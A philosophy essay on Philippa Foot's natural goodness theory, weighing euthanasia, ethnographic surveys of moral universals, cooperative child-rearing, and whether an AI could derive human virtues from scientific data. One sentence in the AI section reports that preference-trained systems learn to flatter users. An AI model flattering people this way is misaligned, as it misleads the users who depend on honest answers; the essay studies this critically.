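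The argument shows that agents must value their own agency, but it gives less support to the claim that they must respect agency in others. A raider can agree that breaking a man's skull will leave him a defective human being, as blinding him would, and still deny that this gives him a reason to stop. Hacker-Wright replies that sound practical reasoning has to fit the whole human good and doesn't need to start from what the raider wants. But Foot had already said this, and the raider's knowledge of his own agency doesn't make it any easier to prove.

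### Foot and Anscombe on euthanasia

Evidence about raiding or infanticide can't refute Foot's theory on these accounts, because none of the accounts takes the human good from what people commonly do. Woodcock objected in 2015 that if no facts about human behaviour can count against a picture of the human form, the theory gives us no way to tell which of several competing pictures is correct. This is known as the indeterminacy objection. In *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, Moosavi explains it as the charge that making natural goodness depend on good practical reasoning leaves the theory with no informative moral content.

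Foot and Anscombe disagreed about euthanasia, a question that tests this. In "Euthanasia", Foot argued that killing a person who wants to die can be an act of charity if his life has lost the basic goods that make life worth having. Anscombe held that deliberately killing an innocent person is murder, even at his own request. On Foot's picture of human life, a life can stop being a good to the person who lives it, and others can help him by ending it. On Anscombe's, a human being has a worth that doesn't depend on how his life is going, and respect for this worth rules out killing him.

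Evidence about how well doctors can control pain, or whether relatives put pressure on the dying, can affect the debate. In Oregon, where doctors may prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients who ask for them, the state's annual reports show that patients mention losing their autonomy much more often than pain. But Foot and Anscombe could have accepted all such evidence and still disagreed.

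Knowledge from within doesn't settle the question either. According to a note in Lott's paper, Anscombe believed that a just person has connatural knowledge of "the worth of a human being". Foot could have said that a charitable person recognises when death would be a mercy. Both had spent their lives thinking about ethics, and neither was reasoning like the merely clever man. Hacker-Wright's argument supports each of them in part, since euthanasia destroys a person's agency but may also be what he has chosen as an agent. Both also kept examining their views, as McDowell would advise.

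Woodcock is right that the theory doesn't favour either side here. Moosavi agrees, but replies that it was never supposed to. On her reading, the theory explains what makes a moral judgment true, and people have to find out which judgments are true through ordinary moral argument. This is reasonable, since a theory can explain what numbers are without showing whether a particular equation has a solution. But the reply is not available to anyone who hoped, as Foot sometimes seems to have done, that facts about human life would show which moral opinions are correct.

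### Must a form of life be able to last?

Runge (2024), in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism as a Metaethical Route to Virtue-Ethical Longtermism*, makes a proposal that could reduce the indeterminacy, although his subject is what we owe to future generations. He argues that a description of a life form is valid only if a species that lived that way could sustain itself. Suppose someone claims that a pair of mute swans produces a single egg in its lifetime. Each generation would be half the size of the one before, so 1,024 swans would dwindle to one in ten generations. The claim can't belong to a correct natural history of the swan, however many swans it fits now. A description must also account for normal dangers. If only one frog's egg in a thousand survives, each pair needs about two thousand eggs to replace itself.

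Runge thinks this requirement also applies to creatures with reason. People can decide how to live, but good human reasoning is still part of how the species survives. If most or even all of us came to think it rational to use up everything for our own pleasure and leave our descendants to die out, our reasoning would be defective. He concludes that because humans can foresee distant threats, they must sometimes prepare for dangers that will affect only much later generations.

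The requirement applies to the description as a whole, so it doesn't imply that everyone ought to have children, an idea Foot rejected. A species can easily sustain itself if some of its members are celibate. The requirement rules out some descriptions of human life, such as one in which celibacy is right for everyone, but most of the descriptions people argue about meet it. Societies that raided their neighbours lasted for centuries, and the human species could survive whether Foot or Anscombe was right about euthanasia.

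The requirement also has an odd result in one of Runge's own examples, the Stephens Island wren, a small flightless bird that lived on an island off New Zealand until cats arrived in the nineteenth century. On his view, once cats were breeding on the island, the old description of the wren was no longer valid, and wrens that lived just as their parents had could no longer count as good. It seems more natural to say that they were sound wrens in a place where wrens couldn't survive. If so, a description of a life form can be true even if the species can't survive in its present surroundings by living that way.

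### Is the view still a form of naturalism?

If nobody can use scientific methods to establish what is good in human beings, calling the view naturalism may seem misleading. Odenbaugh takes ethical naturalism to mean that the sciences can study moral properties, and by that standard Lott and Thompson are not naturalists. Another common definition requires a naturalist to explain moral facts in non-normative terms. Foot's followers don't do this either, because the natural goodness they appeal to is already normative.

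The philosopher Jonathan Dancy concluded that someone could accept Aristotelian naturalism and be a non-naturalist. Moosavi reports that Lott agrees. Lott wants to preserve the autonomy of ethics, the principle that nobody can derive moral conclusions from scientific findings alone, and he thinks Foot's and Hursthouse's theories are compatible with it. He therefore writes that Aristotelian naturalism "is not committed to accepting metaphysical naturalism", the doctrine that moral facts are natural facts. On this reading, "naturalism" means only that the view is about human nature. Moosavi suggests that "naturist" would be a better name for such a view.

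She thinks Lott gives up too much, because how we know a fact doesn't determine whether it is natural. Whether moral facts are natural depends on whether they are special compared with facts that everyone already accepts as part of nature. Her full argument from continuity has four steps.

1. Plants and animals are part of nature.
2. What is good or defective in them depends on their life forms, so facts about their goodness are natural too.
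3. Natural goodness in human beings is goodness of the same kind, so it is also natural.
4. Moral goodness is a form of natural goodness in human beings, so moral goodness is natural.

The argument is compatible with Jordan's reply to Woodcock that Foot's standard for human beings doesn't come from what is typical of them. The standard for an oak doesn't come from what most oaks are like either.

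Critics of Foot's biology attack the second step, but the third is harder to defend, because practical reason seems very different from anything in an oak. Moosavi admits that a judgment about someone's eyesight doesn't give him a reason to act in the way that a judgment about his reasoning does. She answers, as Thompson does, that practical reason is still a power of a particular species, like sight. She calls this part of the theory underdeveloped.

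Moosavi is right that having a special way of knowing something doesn't make it unnatural. People know their own headaches in a way that nobody else can, yet headaches are natural. But a doctor can also learn that someone has a headache from what the patient says and does, and anyone who studies oaks, human or not, can discover that shallow roots are a defect. If a Martian could not discover by any amount of study that it was wrong to throw away the dead man's poems, moral goodness would differ in this respect from both headaches and the goodness of roots. Moosavi would then need a further reason to say that moral goodness and the goodness of roots are of the same kind.

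## What do biology and ethnography show about how human beings live?

Biologists and ethnographers can discover facts about human beings that reflection can't, such as how many years a child depends on others or whether the Maasai and the Koreans praise the same conduct. Anyone writing a monograph on human beings, like the one Thompson's expert wrote on the umbrella jelly, would need such facts. Foot needs some of them too, because her case for the virtues starts from children's helplessness and people's need to cooperate.

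### Growing up slowly, with help

Kotler and Haig (2018), in *The tempo of human childhood*, compare human beings with the other great apes. The figures are in years.

| Species | Mother's age at first birth | Age at weaning | Time between births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonobo | 14.2 | 4–5 | 4–6 |
| Chimpanzee | 13.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Gorilla | 10.0 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Orangutan | 15.6 | 7–8 | 7–8 |
| Human being | 19.5 | 2–3 | 3.7 |

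A young chimpanzee can feed itself by the time it stops nursing. A human child stops at two or three, but its first permanent molar doesn't come through until about six, and until then it needs specially prepared food. According to *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth* (2026), human beings are the only primates with such a long gap between weaning and the first permanent molar. Women give birth about as often as gorillas do, but a human child, unlike a young gorilla, is still dependent when the next one is born. If children need intensive feeding for about seven years and are born every 3.7 years, a mother usually has two to feed at once.

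She can manage this because other people help. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that ape mothers provide almost all the care of their infants, while in human societies fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of it once early infancy is over. Biologists call a species a cooperative breeder if animals other than the parents help to raise the young. According to *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, 9 per cent of bird species and perhaps 3 per cent of mammal species are cooperative breeders. In more than 30 per cent of primate species, infants get at least a little food from someone other than the mother. Human beings and a family of small South American monkeys, the marmosets and tamarins, are the only primates whose young are fed extensively by helpers as well as by their parents.

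Even two parents often cannot feed their children without help. *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* describes fieldwork by Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado among South American foragers, in which a husband and wife could not get enough food for themselves and their children. An Ache hunter in Paraguay might bring home very little meat for three months because of illness, injury or bad luck, so his children ate what other families shared. *Who Was Helping?* points out that male chimpanzees share meat mostly with allies and with females ready to mate, whereas human hunters share with the wider community. These findings support Foot's premise about dependence better than the helplessness of babies alone does.

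How helpless human babies are depends on the measure. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) compares several. A newborn human has about 30 per cent of its adult brain mass and a newborn chimpanzee about 40 per cent, which would make human birth seven months early. A model based on body size, brain size and way of life predicts a pregnancy of eleven months, which would make it only two months early. Across hundreds of traits, human newborns are about as mature as other newborn apes, except that they take much longer to move about by themselves.

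Some researchers think early birth benefits the brain by giving it more to learn from. Burkart and colleagues doubt this, because premature babies get even more stimulation and tend to do worse later. In a Danish study of 1.2 million children, those born prematurely had lower school grades even after the researchers allowed for illness and parents' education. This is only indirect evidence about babies born at full term. The dispute matters for Foot's account of function because helplessness at birth might serve no function in human life and be merely a drawback of having large brains.

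In Kotler and Haig's account, early weaning lets a mother have her next child sooner but may harm the child she weans. Natural selection favours a gene that makes a child give up milk early if *rB* > *C*, where *B* is the mother's gain, *C* is the child's loss, and *r* is the chance that the mother carries a copy of the same gene. Suppose that *B* is 1.5, *C* is 1, and the mother's later children have other fathers. For an ordinary gene, *r* is ½, and ½ × 1.5 is less than 1, so selection opposes early weaning. For genes that work only when they come from the mother, *r* is 1, so selection favours early weaning. For genes that work only when they come from the father, *r* is 0, so selection opposes early weaning however much the mother gains. Kotler and Haig report that genes of the maternal type do tend to speed up human childhood, and genes of the paternal type to slow it down. A naturalist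 who tried to define the right age for weaning by what serves reproduction would therefore have to specify whose reproduction they meant.

Language seems easier to include in the monograph. Every known society has one, and deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language in the late 1970s and 1980s without being taught one. The contrast with other apes is less sharp than it once seemed. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues showed that wild bonobos combine calls so that one modifies the meaning of another. Male orangutans in Sumatra call in the evening in the direction they will travel the next day. But the call does not commit an orangutan to going that way, and the practices Anscombe and Foot discuss need a language in which people can commit themselves.

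### The Universal People

Biology provides little evidence about whether people everywhere have similar customs. The anthropologist Donald Brown gave a famous answer in his book *Human Universals* (1991), which includes an imaginary ethnography of the "Universal People", who have every trait that Brown thought all known peoples share. In his 2017 retrospective essay, titled "Human Universals (1991)", Brown recalls that he took up the subject partly because he had lost a bet. As a typical relativist of the time, he had bet against a colleague's claim that certain sex differences in sexual behaviour are universal.

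He was also impressed that, in the early 1980s, other researchers had rejected three well-known counterexamples on the basis of fieldwork. Margaret Mead had written that women were dominant among the Tchambuli of New Guinea and that Samoan adolescents were free of stress, and Benjamin Lee Whorf had written that the Hopi had no sense of time. Ethnographers can evidently exaggerate how exotic a people is, as well as read their own customs into it.

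Donald E. Brown compiled his list of human universals in 1989, mainly from behaviour and speech that ethnographers had noticed, according to the headnote reproduced in Listography's *Donald E. Brown's list of human universals*. The list leaves out traits that only most cultures have. The version that Steven Pinker printed in *The Blank Slate* (Brown 2002, *Human Universals*) includes baby talk, affection, beliefs about death and false beliefs, as well as both rape and its prohibition. Being on the list therefore can't make something a standard for human beings, and Brown never suggested that it could.

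Brown did not check each trait across a sample of societies. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, who later did this for seven kinds of conduct, remark that his book contains no data and that its claims are hypotheses. Brown concedes that many ethnographies omit the details one would need, and that he would now reconsider including the Oedipus complex. He also holds that a trait can be universal without belonging to human nature. Cooking with fire, for example, is an invention. According to the abstract of *Human universals and their implications* (Brown 2000), some universals spread from people to people in ancient times, and others arise because everybody meets the same conditions.

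### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people in every society would consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting property.

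They used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, and studied 60 societies that earlier researchers had chosen from it to represent the regions of the world. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and the work of a trained ethnographer who had stayed more than a year and knew the language. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the authors read every paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant.

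Before the readers discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for dividing disputed goods, because the third reader had counted any praise of sharing as an example. After discussion they had 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was considered good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer wrote that people admired a man who stole openly because it showed he wasn't afraid.

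The result is striking, but the method made a high score likely. A paragraph counted as evidence of approval if it just mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights", and when an English-speaking ethnographer writes "loyalty", the word usually already implies praise. Curry and colleagues did not code for indifference, although they told a reviewer that they had seen no case of it. They found praise for respecting property in 90 per cent of societies, but for dividing disputed goods in only 15 per cent. For the Somali and the Khasi, they found only one of the seven values. Where a value is missing, it may be only that nobody wrote about it, since they found more of the values in societies with more text in the archive.

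In comments published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what could refute the theory, given that some utilitarians see no special duty to kin and anarchists reject deference. He also thought it left out much of morality, such as treatment of the dead and the wrongness of punching a stranger in the face. Curry and colleagues replied that people condemn hitting someone when it is uncooperative, but approve of it in self-defence or as punishment. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban objected that people can agree on a value and disagree about what it requires. In an experiment they cite, a player who did three times as much work as another thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to the work, while the other thought it fairer to divide them equally.

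The philosopher David Wong pointed to conflicts between values. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Curry and colleagues found 18 passages about such conflicts. They had the impression that some societies put family before group and others put group before family, but they could not measure this. For Foot this is a serious limitation, because whether someone reasons well often depends on how much weight she gives each consideration.

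The list of behaviours is a larger problem for anyone who hopes to draw moral conclusions from the study. The examples of helping one's family include avenging a relative's death, and those of helping one's group include favouring its members and going to war for it. Respect for property requires only that people don't steal "from your group at least". A band of raiders that shared its plunder fairly and obeyed its chief could do well on all seven behaviours. Curry and colleagues measured whether ethnographers report that people approve of a behaviour, and the raiders' victims might not approve of what the raiders do.

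### Counting words in 256 societies

Because reading thousands of paragraphs by hand is slow, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) tried to automate the work in *Moral universals*. They listed words associated with each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "mediator" for fairness. They then expanded the lists with a lexical database and removed the incorrect synonyms it suggested. A program counted these words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60.

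They used the 60 societies to compare the program with the human readers. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

| Value | Readers, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
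| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

(The program counted generosity together with bravery, so that row doesn't compare like with like.)

Alfano and colleagues report that the program agreed with the readers about 80 per cent of the time, but this figure is misleading because most paragraphs mention none of the values. The readers marked 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs as praising help to family. The program found 110 of these and wrongly flagged 469 others, so about four out of five of its positive results were false. A program that always answered "no" for this value would have been right 94 per cent of the time. Word counts also can't distinguish a paragraph that praises family loyalty from one that condemns it.

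Alfano and colleagues acknowledge these errors, but argue that the program probably overestimates how common the values are by about the same amount everywhere, so the values are about as common in the 196 new societies as in the first 60. This is plausible, since moral words were similarly frequent in both groups. But the study is a weak replication because it used the same archive and theory as the first, and Curry worked on both.

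The passages that Alfano and colleagues read for themselves are more informative. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung, foragers of southern Africa, attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and Greek shepherds admired a thief clever enough to escape, even when he had stolen from them. The researchers interpret most such cases as conflicts between two of the seven values, with bravery outweighing property. That may be correct about the thieves, but the !Kung seem not to prize bravery in battle. The archive is mostly in English and consists mainly of outsiders' descriptions of whole societies, so it rarely records whether women or the poor agreed with what the ethnographer heard.

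### How much people vary

Psychologists could try to fill these gaps by asking people directly, but for a long time they mostly asked Westerners. Jeffrey Arnett found that 96 per cent of the participants in studies published in leading journals between 2003 and 2007 came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12 per cent of the world's population. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that such people are unusual in many ways, and called them WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

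One of their examples was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on which way the arrowheads at its ends point. American students were very susceptible to it, and San foragers in the Kalahari hardly at all. In 2025 Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued that the illusion does not come from culture. Several other species experience it, and children who were born blind experience it within days of surgery that gives them sight. Reports that people differ across cultures therefore need checking as much as reports of universals do.

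The same is true of moral judgment. In 2016 Clark Barrett and colleagues compared ten societies and found that people on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, gave much less weight to whether someone had done harm on purpose than people in Los Angeles did. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (Cognition and Culture), Dan Sperber objected that the researchers had told the islanders a story about strangers, although nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. He thought the researchers had substituted statistics for ethnographic detail.

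Purity is one of the clearest cases of variation. In a questionnaire study of 3,902 people in 19 nations, described in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, concern for purity was the value most strongly related to cultural differences, and it was stronger in less WEIRD societies. Purity is not among the seven kinds of cooperation, and *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* counts this omission against the theory. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (Feder, 2025) also questions whether schemes of universal moral foundations cover everything people have cared about.

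Concern for outsiders varies too. Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities told more stories about trust and about values that apply to everybody. Trade may have widened people's sympathies, though Enke calls his evidence for a causal effect tentative. By contrast, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found a widespread tendency to judge the same offence less harshly if it happened long ago or far away, or if an authority had approved of it. If a habit of judgment were sound just because it was widespread, this finding would count in favour of excusing distant cruelty.

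### Three scientific notions of human nature

Philosophers of science have proposed several ways to turn such findings into an account of human nature without assuming that humans share an essence. Edouard Machery (2008) defines human nature as the properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. This definition includes walking on two legs but excludes the belief that water is wet, because people acquire that belief by learning about water.

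Grant Ramsey (2013) thought this left out too much of what makes people different from one another. He defined human nature as the patterns in which traits occur together or follow one another across all the lives that existing human beings could lead. If children who hear a language early usually speak it fluently, and children who hear none do not, both facts are part of those patterns.

In *What's Left of Human Nature?* (2018), Maria Kronfeldner separates three purposes that the old idea of a human essence was supposed to serve: classifying, describing and explaining human beings. She classifies them by descent. She describes human nature as the traits that are typical of people and stable over many generations, and she explains those traits by the developmental resources that people inherit biologically. She also warns that talk of human nature has often helped people to treat others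 as less than human.

Suppose a virus destroyed the sense of smell in most people and their descendants. On Machery's definition, smell would no longer be part of human nature, since most people would lack it. Kronfeldner would eventually have to drop it from the description of what is typical. Ramsey would record lives with and without smell, and his account would give no grounds for calling either kind defective. Thompson could still write that human beings smell their food, and infer that something was wrong with most people alive. Machery's, Kronfeldner's and Ramsey's definitions don't support that inference, because they summarise what people are like or how they came to be so. They were not meant to establish how anyone ought to be, so this isn't a fault, but a writer of natural history can use them only as evidence.

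According to Robson (2024), in *Mary Midgley's meta-ethics and Neo-Aristotelian naturalism*, the British philosopher Mary Midgley, a contemporary of Foot's, took a species' nature to be both an inherited pattern of powers and tendencies and a standard for its members. A wolf that brutally mistreated its cubs would be acting out of character for a wolf, which she thought showed that something was wrong. She saw a problem with this view, and imagined an extraterrestrial who had studied our wars and massacres and concluded that slaughter was natural to us. Robson suggests that she could answer by appealing to the balance between our motives. But people can disagree about which balance is best even when they agree about what the motives are.

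### Nussbaum's list

In "Human Functioning and Social Justice" (1992), Martha Nussbaum drew on stories to ask which features people rely on when they recognise others as human across great distances of time and place. Myths often describe beings that are almost human. Homer's Cyclopes, for example, look roughly human but live in isolation and care nothing for one another. Nussbaum thinks such stories show that we regard fellowship as part of being human. Her list of these features includes mortality, the body and its needs, pleasure and pain, thought, early dependence, practical reason, ties to other people and to nature, play, and the separateness of each life.

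Several of these entries could also appear in a biologist's monograph, but Nussbaum justifies them differently. She asks whether we would still call a life human if it had no play or practical reason in it, rather than how many people play or reason about their lives, and she accepts that the answer is a judgment of value. She also distinguishes two thresholds. A life below the lower one is too impoverished to count as human, and a life between the two is human but not good.

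This method avoids the awkward results of a survey, because raiding could not get onto Nussbaum's list however common it was. But it has trouble with people who have very severe cognitive disabilities. On the 1992 account, someone who can't reason about her life at all seems to fall below the lower threshold. Thompson's account avoids this problem, because such a person has the human life form whatever she can do, just as a jelly without tentacles is still an umbrella jelly. Nussbaum also relies on storytellers to have noticed what matters, and few of the people whose stories survive did chores such as fetching water. Her list is best understood as a product of the kind of reflection Hursthouse recommends, using material from many cultures.

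### From "found widely" to "good"

The finding that several adults help care for an infant is among the best supported in this literature, so it is a good example to follow from observation to evaluation. Researchers can establish by observation that this practice is widespread. They have found helpers in every culture they have studied, although the helper may be a grandmother in one place and a father or an older sister in another.

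Calling shared care characteristic of human beings means that it has a place in how they live and explains other parts of that life. It explains how women can wean early, bear another child and still keep the first one alive, much as the umbrella jelly's way of swimming explains the shape of its bell. Understood this way, the claim doesn't depend on how common shared care is. If most mothers in some future city raised their babies alone, it would still be true, and their exhaustion would be some evidence for it. The evidence also counts against the competing description that human beings raise children in self-sufficient couples, since the couples Hill and Hurtado studied could not feed their children on their own. It doesn't establish grandmothers or fathers as the proper helpers, so the natural history should include only the fact that mothers have helpers.

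The arrangement is also good by the test Foot uses for plants and animals. *Girls in early childhood increase food returns of nursing women* cites research linking help with childcare to higher fertility and to better health and survival among children. A human group in which nobody would hold another's baby would be defective in roughly the same way as a wolf pack that wouldn't hunt together. But the same reasoning applies to marmosets, and no one thinks an unhelpful marmoset is unjust. This reasoning can also lead to a grimmer conclusion, since human and marmoset mothers both give less care when they expect less help, and infanticide may sometimes be the extreme case.

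To get from there to a virtue, one has to add that a child's need is a reason for an aunt or a neighbour to help, and that someone who ignores it without a good excuse is reasoning badly. Biologists can show how great the need is and what happens when nobody meets it, but not how the aunt should weigh it against her own work or children. Among the BaYaka, forest foragers in the Republic of Congo, nursing mothers bring back more food when they have young girls with them. The arrangement feeds the family and lets the mother have her next child sooner. These benefits don't settle whether it is fair to the girls, because that depends on what they are owed.

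## Could an AI learn the facts about the human form from the sciences?

An AI system could read every ethnography in the archives, as well as the medical journals and primatologists' field notes, which no human scholar has time to do. If moral goodness is natural goodness, the system might work out which traits are human virtues from facts about what humans need, as a botanist works out which roots are good in an oak. Its conclusions would then do more than repeat human moral opinions, and people could use them to correct those opinions.

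The idea is attractive because developers now teach AI systems how to behave largely through people's judgments. In one common method, people say which of two answers they prefer, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that people reward agreement more readily than correction, so the systems learn to flatter them. Someone who studied only people's preferences might conclude that flattery is good for them, but evidence of what happens to flattered people might not support that conclusion.

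### From the archive to the will

The AI's task has four steps, which follow Thompson's account of natural history and Foot's derivation.

1. Collect descriptions of what human beings do and what happens to them.
2. Form natural-historical judgments from these descriptions, such as "human mothers raise their children with help".
3. Pick out the features that have a function in human life.
4. Derive standards for the will, by saying what a person who reasons well treats as a reason.

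The first step requires wide reading and a way to tell what an author saw from what he guessed. The second requires more than counting cases, since scurvy was common among sailors on long voyages but does not belong in a description of how human beings live.

Some features are easy to sort at the third step. On Foot's view, a human being who lacks the mental capacity to learn language or to work with others plainly has a defect (Levy 2009, *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*). But Foot denied that the human good is just survival and reproduction, so the AI can't sort every human trait by the ends she used for wolves. At the fourth step, it also has to weigh the reasons against each other.

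The steps differ in how people could check the results. To test the second, biologists could ask the AI to describe a newly discovered jellyfish from a few specimens, then go back to the reef to see whether it was right. The fourth has no similar test. If the AI concluded that a promise to a dead friend gives no one a reason to do anything, no later observation would show that it was mistaken. People could only compare its conclusion with their own moral judgment, which they had hoped to improve.

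### Ducks, mosquitoes and Canadians

Researchers have tested something close to the second step by studying how language models, which are AI systems trained on text, handle generic sentences. People accept "lions have manes" and reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. In 2022 Ryu and colleagues asked people to rate 84 such sentences. For the 64 that ascribe a feature to a kind, they found that two things largely predicted whether people accepted the sentence. One was how common the feature is in the kind (*P*, from 0 to 100). The other was how strongly the feature suggests that something belongs to the kind (*C*, from −3 to 3). Their formula for acceptability, also on a scale from −3 to 3, was

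*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*.

In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to twelve language models and added 732 sentences from ordinary texts. The models combined the two factors much as people do, though less clearly.

Thompson would not want an AI to write natural history by this formula. If people put *P* at 5 and *C* at 2 for "mosquitoes carry malaria", *A* is about 0.6, and they accept the sentence. For "the umbrella jelly's egg develops into an adult", *A* is about −1.8, which means clear rejection, because only 0.4 per cent of the eggs do so and *C* is at most 0, since other jellies' eggs develop too. A system that relied on the formula would therefore include carrying malaria in the mosquito's natural history but omit development into an adult from the jelly's.

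The formula accounts for only 55 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, so people must also be responding to other things, and one seems to be whether a feature is characteristic of the kind. Most Canadians are right-handed, but people reject the sentence "Canadians are right-handed", as did most of the larger models. Every model rated features like laying eggs in ducks as more characteristic than features that are merely common, like radios in cars, or merely striking, like malaria in mosquitoes. Abassy and colleagues also altered the internal activity of six smaller models along the direction associated with "characteristic", and the models' acceptance of generic sentences rose. This suggests that the distinction helps to produce the models' answers. But an earlier study by Hu and colleagues, which they cite, found that models mostly lost the distinction once the researchers controlled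 for how common the features were.

A natural historian must also reason correctly from generic statements to individuals. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference that allow exceptions. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", we may infer that Tweety flies, but we should withdraw that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Several of the best models did well on many patterns, but most of the 28 either confused such tentative inferences with strict ones or treated "birds fly" as if it meant that all birds fly. Asking a model to reason step by step often made its answers worse. The hope doesn't depend on any one year's scores, and newer models may well have overcome these errors.

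Another of their patterns raises a more lasting question. From "adults have driving licences" and "Mary doesn't have a driving licence", we may tentatively infer that Mary isn't an adult. Under Thompson's rule, we would instead infer from premises of the same form that the individual belongs to the kind and is defective. His jellyfish expert had to choose between these inferences when she wondered whether her first specimen was a deformed cross jelly. Neither study tested whether a model can make that choice. There is no obvious reason why one couldn't learn to, since this reasoning appears in thousands of published descriptions of new species.

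### Whose life do the models describe?

An AI that can write a good natural history of jellyfish might still write a poor one of human beings if it mistook one part of humanity for the whole. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve models ten questions from international surveys of values and used the answers to place them on a map that political scientists use to compare countries. One axis runs from concern with survival to concern with self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, landed on the self-expressive side, where Western countries cluster.

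The models' exact positions mean much less, because a friendlier or more combative prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the variation due to wording and chance was larger than the differences between models. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers that fell among those of Catholic European countries and varied less than those of real people.

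The advice AI models give shows a similar slant. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three leading models ten personal dilemmas, on matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, from people in ten countries. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria. For Japan, however, the models treated people as more collectivist than they say they are.

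These figures are less reliable than they look. Two other language models scored the advice and agreed only moderately. The benchmark for arranged marriage was a survey question about divorce, and someone can approve of both or of neither. The Japanese result is still informative because it looks like an old stereotype, and an AI that collected stereotypes would fail at the first step.

A model whose default answers are slanted may still have information about other people. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how one set of models represents countries internally with what people in 43 of those countries told the World Values Survey. Countries that the models represented as similar tended to have similar values, even after allowing for the distance between them. Better training might bring this information out. But matching the surveys would not be success for Foot's purposes, because a survey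 can show that most people in a country think wives should obey their husbands without showing whether they are right.

### Taking the values out of an ethnography

Even an unbiased AI would get much of its evidence from writers who had opinions. In 1930 the anthropologist Robert Redfield published a study of Tepoztlán, a Mexican village whose people he found contented and cooperative. Oscar Lewis studied the same village in the 1940s and found envy, fear and violence. Redfield later suggested that he had asked what the villagers enjoyed, while Lewis had asked what they suffered from. Each may have described accurately what he saw, so removing the evaluative words from both books would not remove the difference between them.

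An editor would have trouble with the nouns and verbs too. If she replaced "stole" with "took", the record would no longer distinguish a theft from a loan or show that the villagers have property. Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "loyal" thick because they both describe and evaluate. McDowell argued that an outsider may be unable to predict where people will next apply such a word unless she sees the point of their evaluation. If so, no neutral description could replace "loyal".

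The AI could depend less on the ethnographers by comparing several accounts of the same people, such as Redfield's and Lewis's, and by using birth registers, weighed meals and recordings of who carries the baby. This would remove many of the ethnographers' own evaluations. The villagers' evaluations should stay, because human beings act for reasons, and a description of how they live has to include what they count as reasons. Even the most careful editing would therefore leave an archive full of moral opinions, each correctly attributed to the people who hold it, and the AI would still have to find out which of them are sound.

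### What do grown children owe their parents?

Whether an AI could learn these facts from the sciences depends on how anyone knows the human form. Suppose an AI is asked whether grown children ought to look after their frail parents. The Confucian tradition treats this as one of a person's first duties, while many people in northern Europe expect the state to provide most of the care.

If people learn about the human form by observation, as they learn about jellyfish, then an AI can learn about it too. It would find that women live for decades after their last child is born, and that grandmothers in many societies feed and look after their grandchildren. In Finnish and Canadian church records, women who lived longer after their childbearing years had more grandchildren. A family that let a useful grandmother starve would be defective by the procedure that Foot applied to wolves.

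But a bedridden parent provides no food, and caring for her takes food and time away from the children. The AI would also read that the Ache sometimes abandoned or killed old people who could no longer keep up with the band. It could conclude that human beings look after their parents only while their parents are useful. This is Woodcock's dilemma again, and a more intelligent AI would still face it. The more the AI knew about what helped human groups survive, the harder it would be to dismiss its conclusion as bad biology.

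A defender might answer that care for the frail does have a function, because everyone expects to grow old and people cooperate more willingly in a group that won't abandon them. An AI could investigate whether this is true, and it might find that bands that left the frail behind raised more children. Hardly anyone would then decide that leaving them was a virtue. On this account, the AI can learn all the facts about the human form, but people would still need a reason to accept what it derived from them.

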